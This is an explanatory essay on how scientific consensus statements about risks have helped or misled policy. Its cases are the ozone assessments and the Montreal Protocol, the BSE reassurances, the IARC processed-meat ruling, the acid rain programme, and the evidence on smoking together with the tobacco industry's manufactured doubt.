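# When Scientific Consensus Statements on a Risk Have Helped and When They Have Misled

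## What is a consensus statement on a risk, and how can it go wrong?

A consensus statement on a risk is a public text that reports what a group of experts agrees on about a danger. In the 1980s, such statements helped governments agree on a treaty to cut the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the same decade, the British government began telling the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease (BSE). It continued to do so until 20 March 1996. On that day, according to the official BSE Inquiry, the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had a new and fatal brain disease, probably caught from BSE. The yearly counts in *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), from the national surveillance unit (NCJDRSU), add up to 165 British deaths from the disease by the end of 2008.

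### Four kinds of statement

In a formal assessment, an authority commissions a panel to synthesize existing research under set procedures, and other experts review the result. An early model was the UN committee on atomic radiation, created in 1955, which evaluates the science and leaves safety standards to other bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, added a step in which governments, now 195 of them, approve its summary for policymakers (the short version that officials read) line by line. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) say this step secures political buy-in but causes delay and may let governments soften the wording.

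An expert committee report usually comes from a smaller group than a formal assessment does and answers a narrower question, often for a single ministry or agency. Its conclusions therefore depend a lot on who sits on the committee and how the ministry or agency words the question. The distinction between the two is loose, since some committees also follow detailed published rules.

A signed statement is an open letter or short declaration whose authority comes from its signatories. In July 1955, Bertrand Russell released a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war signed by himself, Albert Einstein and nine others. Signing is quick, and a list of names doesn't show how sure each signatory is, how closely each has studied the matter, or who declined to sign.

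A survey puts the same questions to many experts separately and reports the spread of their answers. The experts don't have to agree on a text, so disagreement stays visible, and a survey may find no consensus at all. The results can mislead if the experts who reply differ from those who don't, if the questions are poorly worded, or if the respondents hadn't thought about the subject beforehand.

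### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and the risk is how likely and how large that harm is. People often mistake a statement about a hazard for one about a risk, and bacon is a small example.

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things it is convinced cause cancer in humans. According to IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat*, the groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not the size of the danger. Tobacco smoke and asbestos are also in Group 1, and some media reports misread this to mean that hot dogs were as bad as smoking.

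Eating processed meat raises cancer risk far less than smoking does. An analysis of ten studies found about 18% more colorectal cancer for every 50 grams of processed meat a person eats daily, which is roughly one hot dog. The average lifetime chance of that cancer is about 5%, and an 18% increase brings it to about 6%, or about one extra case per hundred people. Smoking multiplies the chance of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. Estimates at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

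Red meat may be a bigger risk than processed meat, even though the evidence that it causes cancer is weaker. IARC placed it one group lower, as "probably" carcinogenic, because chance or bias could still explain its association with cancer. If the association is causal, the same estimates attribute 50,000 deaths a year to red meat, more than to processed meat.

The question also limited which harms counted, because IARC asked only about cancer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health cites 2013 data from the Global Burden of Disease Project, an academic research group, that attributed 644,000 deaths a year from all causes, including heart disease and diabetes, to diets high in processed meat. That is about nineteen times the cancer figure. These limits fit IARC's role, since IARC (2024) describes its programme as hazard identification and leaves risk assessment to other bodies. WHO had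 advised moderation with processed meat since 2002 but was still working on recommended amounts in September 2026, according to its *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026).

### Being right and being of use

Whether a consensus statement was right, given what anyone could have known at the time, is a separate question from whether it helped the people who had to decide.

Whether a statement was a mistake depends on what anyone could have known when it was made, rather than on how things turned out. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of flood may have judged the risk well even if the flood comes. A committee that declares a chemical harmless without testing it has made a mistake, even if the chemical later proves harmless.

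People who work on assessments tend to treat whether an assessment was correct and whether it helped policy as the same question. *Discerning Experts* (2019), a history by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues of assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet, draws on interviews with 42 scientists. Stewart's (2021) review reports its finding that participants generally considered an assessment successful if it had a good effect on policy. An assessment's effect on policy is a poor guide to whether it was correct, because ministers can act on a mistaken report and ignore a sound one.

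What gets a statement used? Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, proposed a test that reached a wider readership through *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). In their account, information has to have three properties at once, in the eyes of each audience that matters:

- It is credible: the audience finds the science plausible and technically adequate.
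- It is salient, or relevant: it bears on a choice that the audience actually faces, and it arrives in time.
- It is legitimate: the audience thinks the process was fair and took account of its values and interests.

An assessment can fail by falling short on just one of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was meant mainly for the countries that had joined the biodiversity treaty, but it answered questions that interested them little, and they mostly ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few scientists from their part of the world. Even technical committees seem to want all three. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough*, a study of how WHO's malaria advisers handled two preventive drug schemes, found that technically good evidence did not by itself bring agreement.

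The three properties also conflict with each other. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Keeping officials out reduces that suspicion but makes the answers less relevant. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* found that many assessments of how the natural world works, including those on ozone, had succeeded, but that assessments of the effects on people had been much less successful at winning trust. Assessments of the effects on people usually have to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, and scientific method can't determine how much weight to give each.

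The test has limits. Cash and colleagues worked from cases such as water management, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. Users of a seasonal forecast soon learn whether it was any good, and Cash and colleagues note that its credibility can change as they learn. With a rare or distant danger, that check may come too late. A more serious limit is that all three properties are perceptions. Most people cannot examine the science themselves, so they judge a statement by who took part and by the organisation's past record. The test therefore predicts whether people will use a statement but doesn't show whether they should, and a false statement from a respected committee can pass it easily. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, reconsidered the three criteria in light of "post-truth" politics and found them still useful, though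 they called their explorations tentative.

An audience can also deny a consensus statement legitimacy for its own reasons. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and their reports criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions, and do not fault the report's rigour.

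### Ways of going wrong

False reassurance makes a danger seem smaller than the evidence allows, often through a statement that is literally true. "There is no evidence of harm" may mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, that nobody has looked, or that the harm takes ten years to appear and only five have passed. Listeners tend to assume the first. Reassurance is not wrong in itself. Decades of studies have converged on the view that approved genetically modified crops are no worse for health than conventional ones, and a panel that refused to report this would also mislead people.

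A false alarm is a warning that describes more danger than the evidence at the time supported. A sound warning can look like a false alarm if the harm never happens. People may have acted on the warning, as governments did over ozone, or the harm may have had a real but only one-in-five chance of happening. The outcome is the same in each case, so telling them apart requires checking the evidence available when the warning was given.

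Both errors can result from premature consensus, in which experts declare agreement before the evidence can support it. The pressure to do so is understandable, because ministers often want an answer quickly and "we don't know" can sound like a failure to do the job.

Vagueness is a less dramatic failure and probably a more common one. In one message about beef, the British government said that BSE was "most unlikely" to pose any risk to humans. One reader could take that to mean one chance in twenty and another one in a million, and those risks call for very different policies. Vague wording also protects the people who write it, because almost no outcome can prove them wrong.

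A consensus statement can also come too late, because good evidence takes time. *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis*, a comparison of Germany, Switzerland and Italy, starts from the expectation that research done to scientific standards may not be ready in time for the people who need advice. Large assessments have traditionally run in cycles of five to seven years, which is tolerable for a slow process in the atmosphere but much less so for artificial intelligence, where capabilities can change within months. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is to report every year for that reason. A statement can come too early as well, before the issue is on anyone's agenda, and go unread.

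The remaining failure, manufactured doubt, comes from outside the panel. An interested party deliberately tries to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, as the tobacco industry did in the best-known case. This works because every honest finding carries some uncertainty that an opponent can quote. Other critics have real scientific objections, and some mainly dislike the policy that would follow. The National Academies committee observed that people in environmental disputes commonly argue about facts when they really disagree about values. These three kinds of opposition can be hard to tell apart from outside, and a panel that treats every critic as a paid one will miss its own mistakes.

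### Six questions for comparing cases

An ozone assessment, a committee on cattle disease and a letter from AI researchers have little in common on the surface. Six questions make it possible to set them side by side:

1. What question did the experts answer, and did it concern a hazard, the size of a risk, or what to do about it?
2. What evidence did they use, and could all of it be wrong for the same reason?
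3. Who did the judging, who chose them, and what did they stand to gain or lose?
4. How did they reach agreement, whether by vote, by negotiating a text, by collecting signatures or by pooling separate answers?
5. How did they report doubt, including the views of members who disagreed?
6. How do they, or their successors, revise the finding when new evidence comes in?

Answering just the first question clears up most of the confusion about the ruling on processed meat. The answers can't be added up into a score for whether a committee is right, because a badly run committee can still reach the correct conclusion, and a well-run one can be wrong when the decisive experiment is still ten years away.

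Famous cases cannot show how often consensus statements fail, either in general or for any one kind. People remember mad cow disease and the ozone layer because of how they ended. The US National Research Council alone has produced up to 200 assessments a year, most of them small, and hardly anyone outside the relevant fields could name five. Suppose that twenty out of a thousand expert reports were badly wrong, and that historians wrote about ten of the failures and five of the successes. Someone who read only the histories would think that two in three reports fail, when the true rate is one in fifty.

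Case studies can suggest causes if used carefully. Once the outcome is known, the memo that correctly predicted it stands out, and it is easy to forget how many equally urgent warnings in other memos proved wrong. Stewart similarly criticised *Discerning Experts* for generalising broadly about science and policy from three cases, though he thought the case-study method worthwhile if readers hold its conclusions provisionally. A single case can show that something is possible, for instance that a scientific caveat can be lost between a report and a minister's speech. To argue that the lost caveat caused the failure, one would also want to know how often caveats are lost from reports that turn out fine.

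## Why did the ozone assessments lead to a treaty before the science was settled?

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had by then shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. He adds that scientists knew of a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, but that most of them considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

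### How CFCs destroy ozone

Companies had made CFCs since the 1930s, and part of the appeal was that they react with almost nothing. They passed the usual industrial safety tests, and nobody considered what they might do thirty miles up. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust at the University of Michigan, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. There seemed to be very little chlorine up there to do it. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, found a source. Their argument runs as follows:

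1. CFCs do not break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy many thousands more ozone molecules before it ends up in a more inert compound. Some CFCs also last more than a century in the atmosphere. This made waiting for proof unusually risky, because the damage would continue for decades after anyone could first measure it.

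### Unsteady estimates

Four times in eight years, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone would eventually be lost if the world kept releasing CFCs. The first two estimates below come from Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the last two from a chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
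| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by over three quarters in the next five. Laboratory chemists kept remeasuring the reaction rates, and modellers kept adding reactions to their models. The European Commission (1980) pointed out that the results also depended heavily on modellers' assumptions about how air moves around the stratosphere. A minister who read only the Academy's reports could reasonably have concluded in 1984 that the danger was fading.

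Still, even the lowest of the Academy's four estimates was a 2% loss of ozone. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy had also calculated that each 1% lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer. A 2% loss would therefore cause at least 24,000. A government that considered 24,000 extra cases too many did not need to know exactly how much ozone would be lost.

Some governments acted early where doing so cost little. The Academy's 1976 report supported Molina and Rowland but advised postponing regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*. Despite what Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* called the Academy's "go-slow attitude", US agencies banned CFCs in aerosols in October 1978. Benedick recalls that the American market for CFC sprays had collapsed by then because so many shoppers had given them up. Sweden also banned most CFC sprays. The European Economic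 Community agreed only to stop raising production of the two main CFCs and to use less of them in aerosols, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

Opponents of further controls could cite the ozone measurements. A technical paper in UNEP's files gives results from three research groups, one of them at the CFC manufacturer Du Pont, for 1970 to 1979. All three found slight increases in ozone, too small to distinguish from no change.

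These groups were tracking the total amount of ozone overhead, where an early loss is hard to detect. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used a climate model to estimate when today's satellites would have detected the loss if they had been flying since 1950. They would have detected it in the upper stratosphere over the tropics in 1957, when the main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. Natural variation in total ozone during the 1950s was at least twice the size of the loss and would have hidden it. By 1974, the loss might have been detectable across nearly the whole upper stratosphere. The result depends on a model, but it suggests that "no measured decline", though true in the 1970s, was weak evidence that ozone was not being lost.

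### One assessment in place of several

In 1979 the Academy and a British government committee studied much the same evidence and published separate reports. A British minister told Parliament that the two reports agreed reasonably well on how much ozone might be lost but differed on how much confidence the estimates deserved (Hansard, 1979). The British committee considered the significance of such estimates doubtful. UNEP's ozone committee had to consider both reports when it met in Paris that November. Other official bodies also issued reports, and the atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur wrote that the opinions in them "sharply differed in certain cases", so a delegation could bring whichever report suited it.

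In 1984 NASA and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, started a joint assessment with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme, the US aviation regulator, the German research ministry and the European Commission. US scientists led the work, but WMO published it, as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists of various nationalities spent more than a year on the report, which ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. It concluded that the two main CFCs were building up quickly in the air and that continued emissions would eventually destroy up to about 9% of the world's ozone.

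That figure was lower than the Academy's 1979 figure, so alarm at the number can't explain why governments now acted. The difference was that European officials had helped sponsor the work, and European delegates would have found it hard to dismiss as American science. Benedick calls this shared body of data "the prerequisite for a political solution" among governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable. In terms of Cash and colleagues' test, the joint assessment added legitimacy to findings that were already fairly credible.

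### Why the models missed the ozone hole

In May 1985, while the assessment was under way, Joe Farman's British group reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so hard to believe.

American and Japanese satellites had been measuring ozone over the same region. According to Benedick, their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models allowed. NASA scientists have since said that the software only flagged the low readings as suspect, and that the team was still checking them when the British paper appeared. In both accounts, people were using the models to decide which observations to trust, which made it harder to use the observations to correct the models. In August 1985 NASA showed satellite images that confirmed the hole.

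The models had only included reactions between gases. In most of the stratosphere, the bulk of the chlorine sits in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, and gas reactions release it slowly. Antarctic winter is different. A ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough to form clouds, as NOAA (2026) explains, and the cloud particles enable the destruction of ozone. On their surfaces the two harmless compounds react with each other and give off chlorine gas:

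HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in September, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the altitude of the hole. The models also lacked another cycle, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules join. This cycle does not need free oxygen atoms, and it destroys most of the ozone at that altitude within weeks.

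Every modelling group had left out the surface reactions, so agreement between the groups was weaker evidence than it looked. The omission is hard to call a mistake, since hardly anyone then suspected that the reactions mattered, but it did make the official estimates too reassuring. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone, until it passed about two parts per billion and the collapse began. In simulations by Guan and colleagues, however, the loss in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica was already detectable in 1976.

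### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries were to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 20% below those levels from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. They were also to freeze consumption of three halons, bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Article 6, which may have mattered more than any of these limits, required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment.

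While delegates in Montreal negotiated the final compromises, scientists were flying a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane through the Antarctic stratosphere. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in ozone so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reviewed all the earlier measurements and reported that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. The panel also attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. The models behind the treaty had not predicted the hole or the extent of the losses elsewhere.

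A 50% cut was now clearly too small, because CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept accumulating even with emissions halved. Its concentration was three parts per billion and would have to fall back to two for the hole to close. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. Two years later, the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

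### What made the treaty possible

Benedick credits science, which he calls "the indispensable element". He was well placed to know, but he had a stake in the story both as the leader of the American negotiators and, by 2005, as president of a council that exists to promote science in environmental decisions.

One way to check his answer is to compare Montreal with Vienna, where negotiators signed a convention on research in March 1985 but failed to agree on any controls. A factor that was the same both times may have been necessary for the treaty, but it can't explain why the second attempt succeeded.

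On both occasions, a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Du Pont alone made roughly a quarter. Having so few producers made a treaty easier to negotiate and police, but it also helped the opposition organise. Company executives often sat on official European delegations, and the Americans once came across a European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

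American leadership explains somewhat more. The United States had pressed unsuccessfully for controls at Vienna, but by 1987 it was pushing harder. American companies had already lost their aerosol market at home, and if further rules were coming, they preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors. But American leadership was shaky. Officials in the Reagan administration tried to have Benedick replaced only months before the final negotiation.

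Most substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals came after the treaty, according to Birmpili (2018), although people often assume they came first. Writing in *Montreal Protocol at 30* as head of the treaty's secretariat, she says that in the 1980s the alternatives either didn't exist or seemed too costly or unfeasible, and that the treaty gave industry the signal to invest in them. Still, negotiators in 1987 could at least believe that replacements would come, because aerosol makers had already switched to other propellants, and Du Pont had said in 1986 that it could develop further substitutes in about five years if the market would pay for them. By 1989 the treaty's technology panel could report that an almost complete phase-out by 2000 was technically feasible, and the London decision would have been much harder without that finding.

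The evidence that science influenced policy is strongest for the period after Montreal. In early March 1988, Du Pont was still telling US senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and within ten days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. For the 1987 agreement itself, the joint assessment, the discovery of the ozone hole and the shift in American industry all came within about two years, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Benedick maintains that the negotiators did not rely on the hole, but he admits it was alarming, and that alarm probably had some effect on the negotiations. The parties probably found it easier to sign before they were sure of the science because the first step was modest and they could revise it.

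### Recovery so far

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for the end of 2026. In November 2026, American government scientists still said recovery was on track for later this century.

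The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

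The treaty's parties exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they expected production to decline and only about 0.5% to leak. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) found instead that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, enough to delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The exempted chemicals include carbon tetrachloride, the solvent that caused the earliest ozone losses.

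Regular review gives the ozone treaty's parties a way to deal with such surprises. In November 2026 they asked their scientists to look further into HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because the amount in the atmosphere doesn't match the emissions that countries report. The treaty's panels still report at least every four years. By contrast, governments in the IPCC failed in October 2026, for the sixth time in a row, to agree on a timeline for their next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

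### The acid rain programme

American research on acid rain in the same decade had far more money but much less influence. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the causes and effects of acid rain over ten years and advise on what to do. It spent more than $500 million, sampled over two thousand lakes and produced more than two dozen technical reports. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the law that cut the pollution. NAPAP's integrated assessment, meant to bring its findings together for lawmakers, did not appear until 1991.

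The programme did publish an interim assessment in 1987, but it damaged the programme's reputation. The executive summary counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was below 5. Some fish suffer in less acidic water, so this threshold made the problem look smaller. Critics accused the programme of playing down the damage, and its director left soon afterwards.

The final report's lateness probably did less harm than one might expect from the dates. A National Academy committee had found in 1983 that acid deposition in eastern North America would fall roughly in proportion to emissions, which was much of the scientific information Congress needed. The main obstacle was political. The Reagan administration opposed controls and called for more research, while Bush had campaigned on a promise to act. The people drafting the law also received some of the programme's data and models before the final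 report was finished.

Even so, NAPAP was poorly designed for the purpose. The ozone negotiators had a joint assessment before the decisive talks, agreed on initial measures and corrected them within three years. NAPAP's planners aimed to deliver one overall conclusion at the end of a decade, and much of the research addressed scientists' questions more closely than those of Congress. The programme's own oversight board concluded in 1991 that such a programme should put assessment ahead of research.

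## How was smoking shown to cause cancer, and how was doubt about it manufactured?

Within ten days of the report that attributed ozone loss to CFCs, Du Pont announced that it would stop making them. Cigarette companies resisted for much longer. The first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, but Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, did not publicly acknowledge the scientific consensus until 1999.

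### The evidence by 1960

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain part of the rise, but deaths were rising as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. The two main suspected causes were polluted air and tobacco.

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared how much 709 people with lung cancer smoked with how much 709 patients without cancer did. Twenty London hospitals told them about cancer patients. For each person with lung cancer they questioned, their interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital.

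Nearly every man in 1940s London smoked, so Doll and Hill's study included few male non-smokers. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it (0.3% against 4.2%). Of the male smokers with lung cancer, 26% smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, about twice the share in the comparison group. Using assumptions they called speculative, Doll and Hill estimated that people over 45 who smoked that much had about fifty times the risk of non-smokers.

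An interviewer who expects cancer patients to be heavy smokers may press them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because their interviewers had questioned 209 patients who they wrongly believed had lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had distorted the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers, but their habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Unexpectedly, though, patients who inhaled seemed to run no greater risk than patients who didn't, and critics brought this up for years.

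Studies of this kind depend on what sick people remember. Doll and Hill therefore began a second study in 1951, in which they asked British doctors about their smoking first, then recorded which of them died and from what causes. The study included more than 34,000 male doctors, according to the Health Foundation. The US Surgeon General, Burney (1959), later quoted the death rates from lung cancer: 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. The rate for heavy smokers was about 24 times the rate for non-smokers. The risk was lower for men who had quit, and lowest for those who had quit at least ten years before.

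An American study of nearly 188,000 men gave similar results, and other evidence did not rely on questionnaires. Researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar, pathologists had found abnormal cells in smokers' airways, and chemists had found substances in smoke that cause cancer in animals. Each kind of evidence had weaknesses. The mouse experiments, for example, tested skin rather than lungs. But the lines of evidence were independent, and errors in patients' memories of their smoking could not explain the tumours in mice.

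Many scientists were slow to accept all this, and at first the tobacco industry played little part in their doubt. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, quotes Doll's surprise at the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and doctors to believe the 1950 findings. Many of them smoked, and few had used statistics to trace the causes of a slow-developing disease.

### Cornfield's argument

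The best remaining objection was that some other difference between smokers and non-smokers, perhaps a gene or a hormone, might make people both want to smoke and prone to lung cancer, in which case smoking itself would be harmless. More studies of the same kind could not rule this out, because the hidden cause would be present in all of them.

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong such a cause would have to be. Their example was an imaginary "hormone X". Suppose that smoking does nothing, that cigarette smokers nevertheless get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, and that hormone X explains the whole difference. Then let:

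- *a* be the risk for people without hormone X;
- *b* be the extra risk for people who have it;
- *s* be the share of smokers who have it;
- *n* be the share of non-smokers who have it.

The average risk is *a* + *sb* for smokers and *a* + *nb* for non-smokers. If the first is nine times the second:

*a* + *sb* = 9(*a* + *nb*)

*sb* = 9*nb* + 8*a*

*s*/*n* = 9 + 8*a*/(*nb*)

The last term can't be negative, so hormone X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have it, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the explanation fails, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Hormone X would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold by itself, because even in the case most favourable to the critics, where every smoker has the hormone and no non-smoker does, smokers' risk is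 only as high as the hormone makes it.

No trait known at the time was linked strongly enough to both smoking and lung cancer to explain the excess risk among smokers. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues concluded that the excess was too large to be explained by a shared cause of smoking and lung cancer. Their argument shows how strong such a cause would have to be, but doesn't prove that none exists. Geneticists later found gene variants that affect both how much people smoke and how often they get lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of the disease by only about 30%, far too little to explain the excess.

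The argument also shows why weaker associations are much harder to settle. To explain away the 18% increase in colorectal cancer for each daily hot dog, a hidden cause would have to be at least 1.18 times as common among people who eat the hot dog, and many habits might be that much more common.

### A committee that the industry could veto

In 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. In their letter, according to AJMC, they sought a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals". Surgeon General Luther Terry announced a committee in June 1962, a few months after the Royal College of Physicians in London published a report against smoking.

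Terry let the industry help choose the members. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* lists the bodies he invited to suggest names, including the four health organisations, the American Medical Association, two federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby. Any of them could strike out any of the about 150 candidates without giving a reason, and nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve. Donald Shopland, an editor of the Surgeon General's reports on smoking since 1962, told the Cancer History Project that two industry representatives also helped draw up the selection criteria. The committee's first staff director lost the job after telling a newspaper that the evidence pointed to a hazard. Half of the ten members chosen were smokers.

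These rules excluded the American researchers who knew the subject best, but they also made it hard for the companies to complain that the committee was biased against them. Similarly, European governments could hardly claim bias in the ozone assessment they had helped to sponsor.

Terry also limited the committee to assessing how large the health hazard was, leaving remedies to a later stage. The members ran no experiments of their own and reviewed more than 7,000 articles. In seven of the studies, which together had followed more than a million men, cigarette smokers died from lung cancer at nearly eleven times the rate of non-smokers.

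The members agreed that statistics alone could not prove a cause, and that they would have to make a judgement. They used five criteria:

- **Consistency:** different studies, using different methods, find the same association.
- **Strength:** the exposed group's risk is many times higher, and preferably rises with the dose.
- **Specificity:** the exposure goes with this disease in particular.
- **Timing:** the exposure comes before the disease.
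- **Coherence:** the association fits what else is known, such as the rise in lung cancer after cigarettes became popular.

Smoking did well on all of these except perhaps specificity, since smokers also died more often of many other diseases. Some statisticians found that suspicious, but it is less so given that smoke contains thousands of chemicals and reaches most of the body through the blood.

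Terry released the report on 11 January 1964. According to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, the committee found that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer and cancer of the larynx in men, was a probable cause of lung cancer in women, and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. The wording about women was more cautious because far fewer women had smoked for long. The committee said that smoking was not a proven cause of heart disease, but that it would be prudent to act as if it were.

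The committee made one large error in calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General's office did not reverse this until 1988. The National Library of Medicine points out that none of the ten members came from psychology or the social sciences. This may have contributed to the error, though the committee was also following the World Health Organization's definitions of addiction at the time.

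The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Cigarette sales per adult fell by about 3% in 1964, the year of the report, then rose slowly for two years. Congress required a weak warning label and barred the states from demanding anything stronger. Over the longer term, smoking fell much further, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. A team led by the biostatistician Theodore Holford estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented eight million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had still caused nearly eighteen million. That estimate covers everything that followed the report, including taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces, and nobody can say how many of those deaths the report alone prevented.

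### "Doubt is our product"

The industry's campaign began a decade before the committee reported. In December 1953, after newspapers had covered the tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The companies wrote that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to pay for research.

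Part of this was defensible in January 1954. The published evidence consisted mostly of comparisons of hospital patients and experiments on mice, the first results from the study of British doctors were still months away, and respectable scientists disagreed. The companies kept saying much the same thing for decades, long after it had stopped being true.

The companies kept their promise about research by creating the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) put the committee's grants at about $3.5 million over six years and described its subject as lung cancer and "all possible suspect factors" behind it. The money went to independent scientists, and much of their work was sound. It still helped the companies, because every study of viruses, heredity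 or air pollution gave them another possible cause to mention, and they could cite any open question as a reason to wait for more research.

The companies' private beliefs became public much later, mainly through lawsuits. In 1958 three scientists working for British tobacco firms toured American laboratories, including the industry's own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a strategy memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. After a nine-month trial, a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

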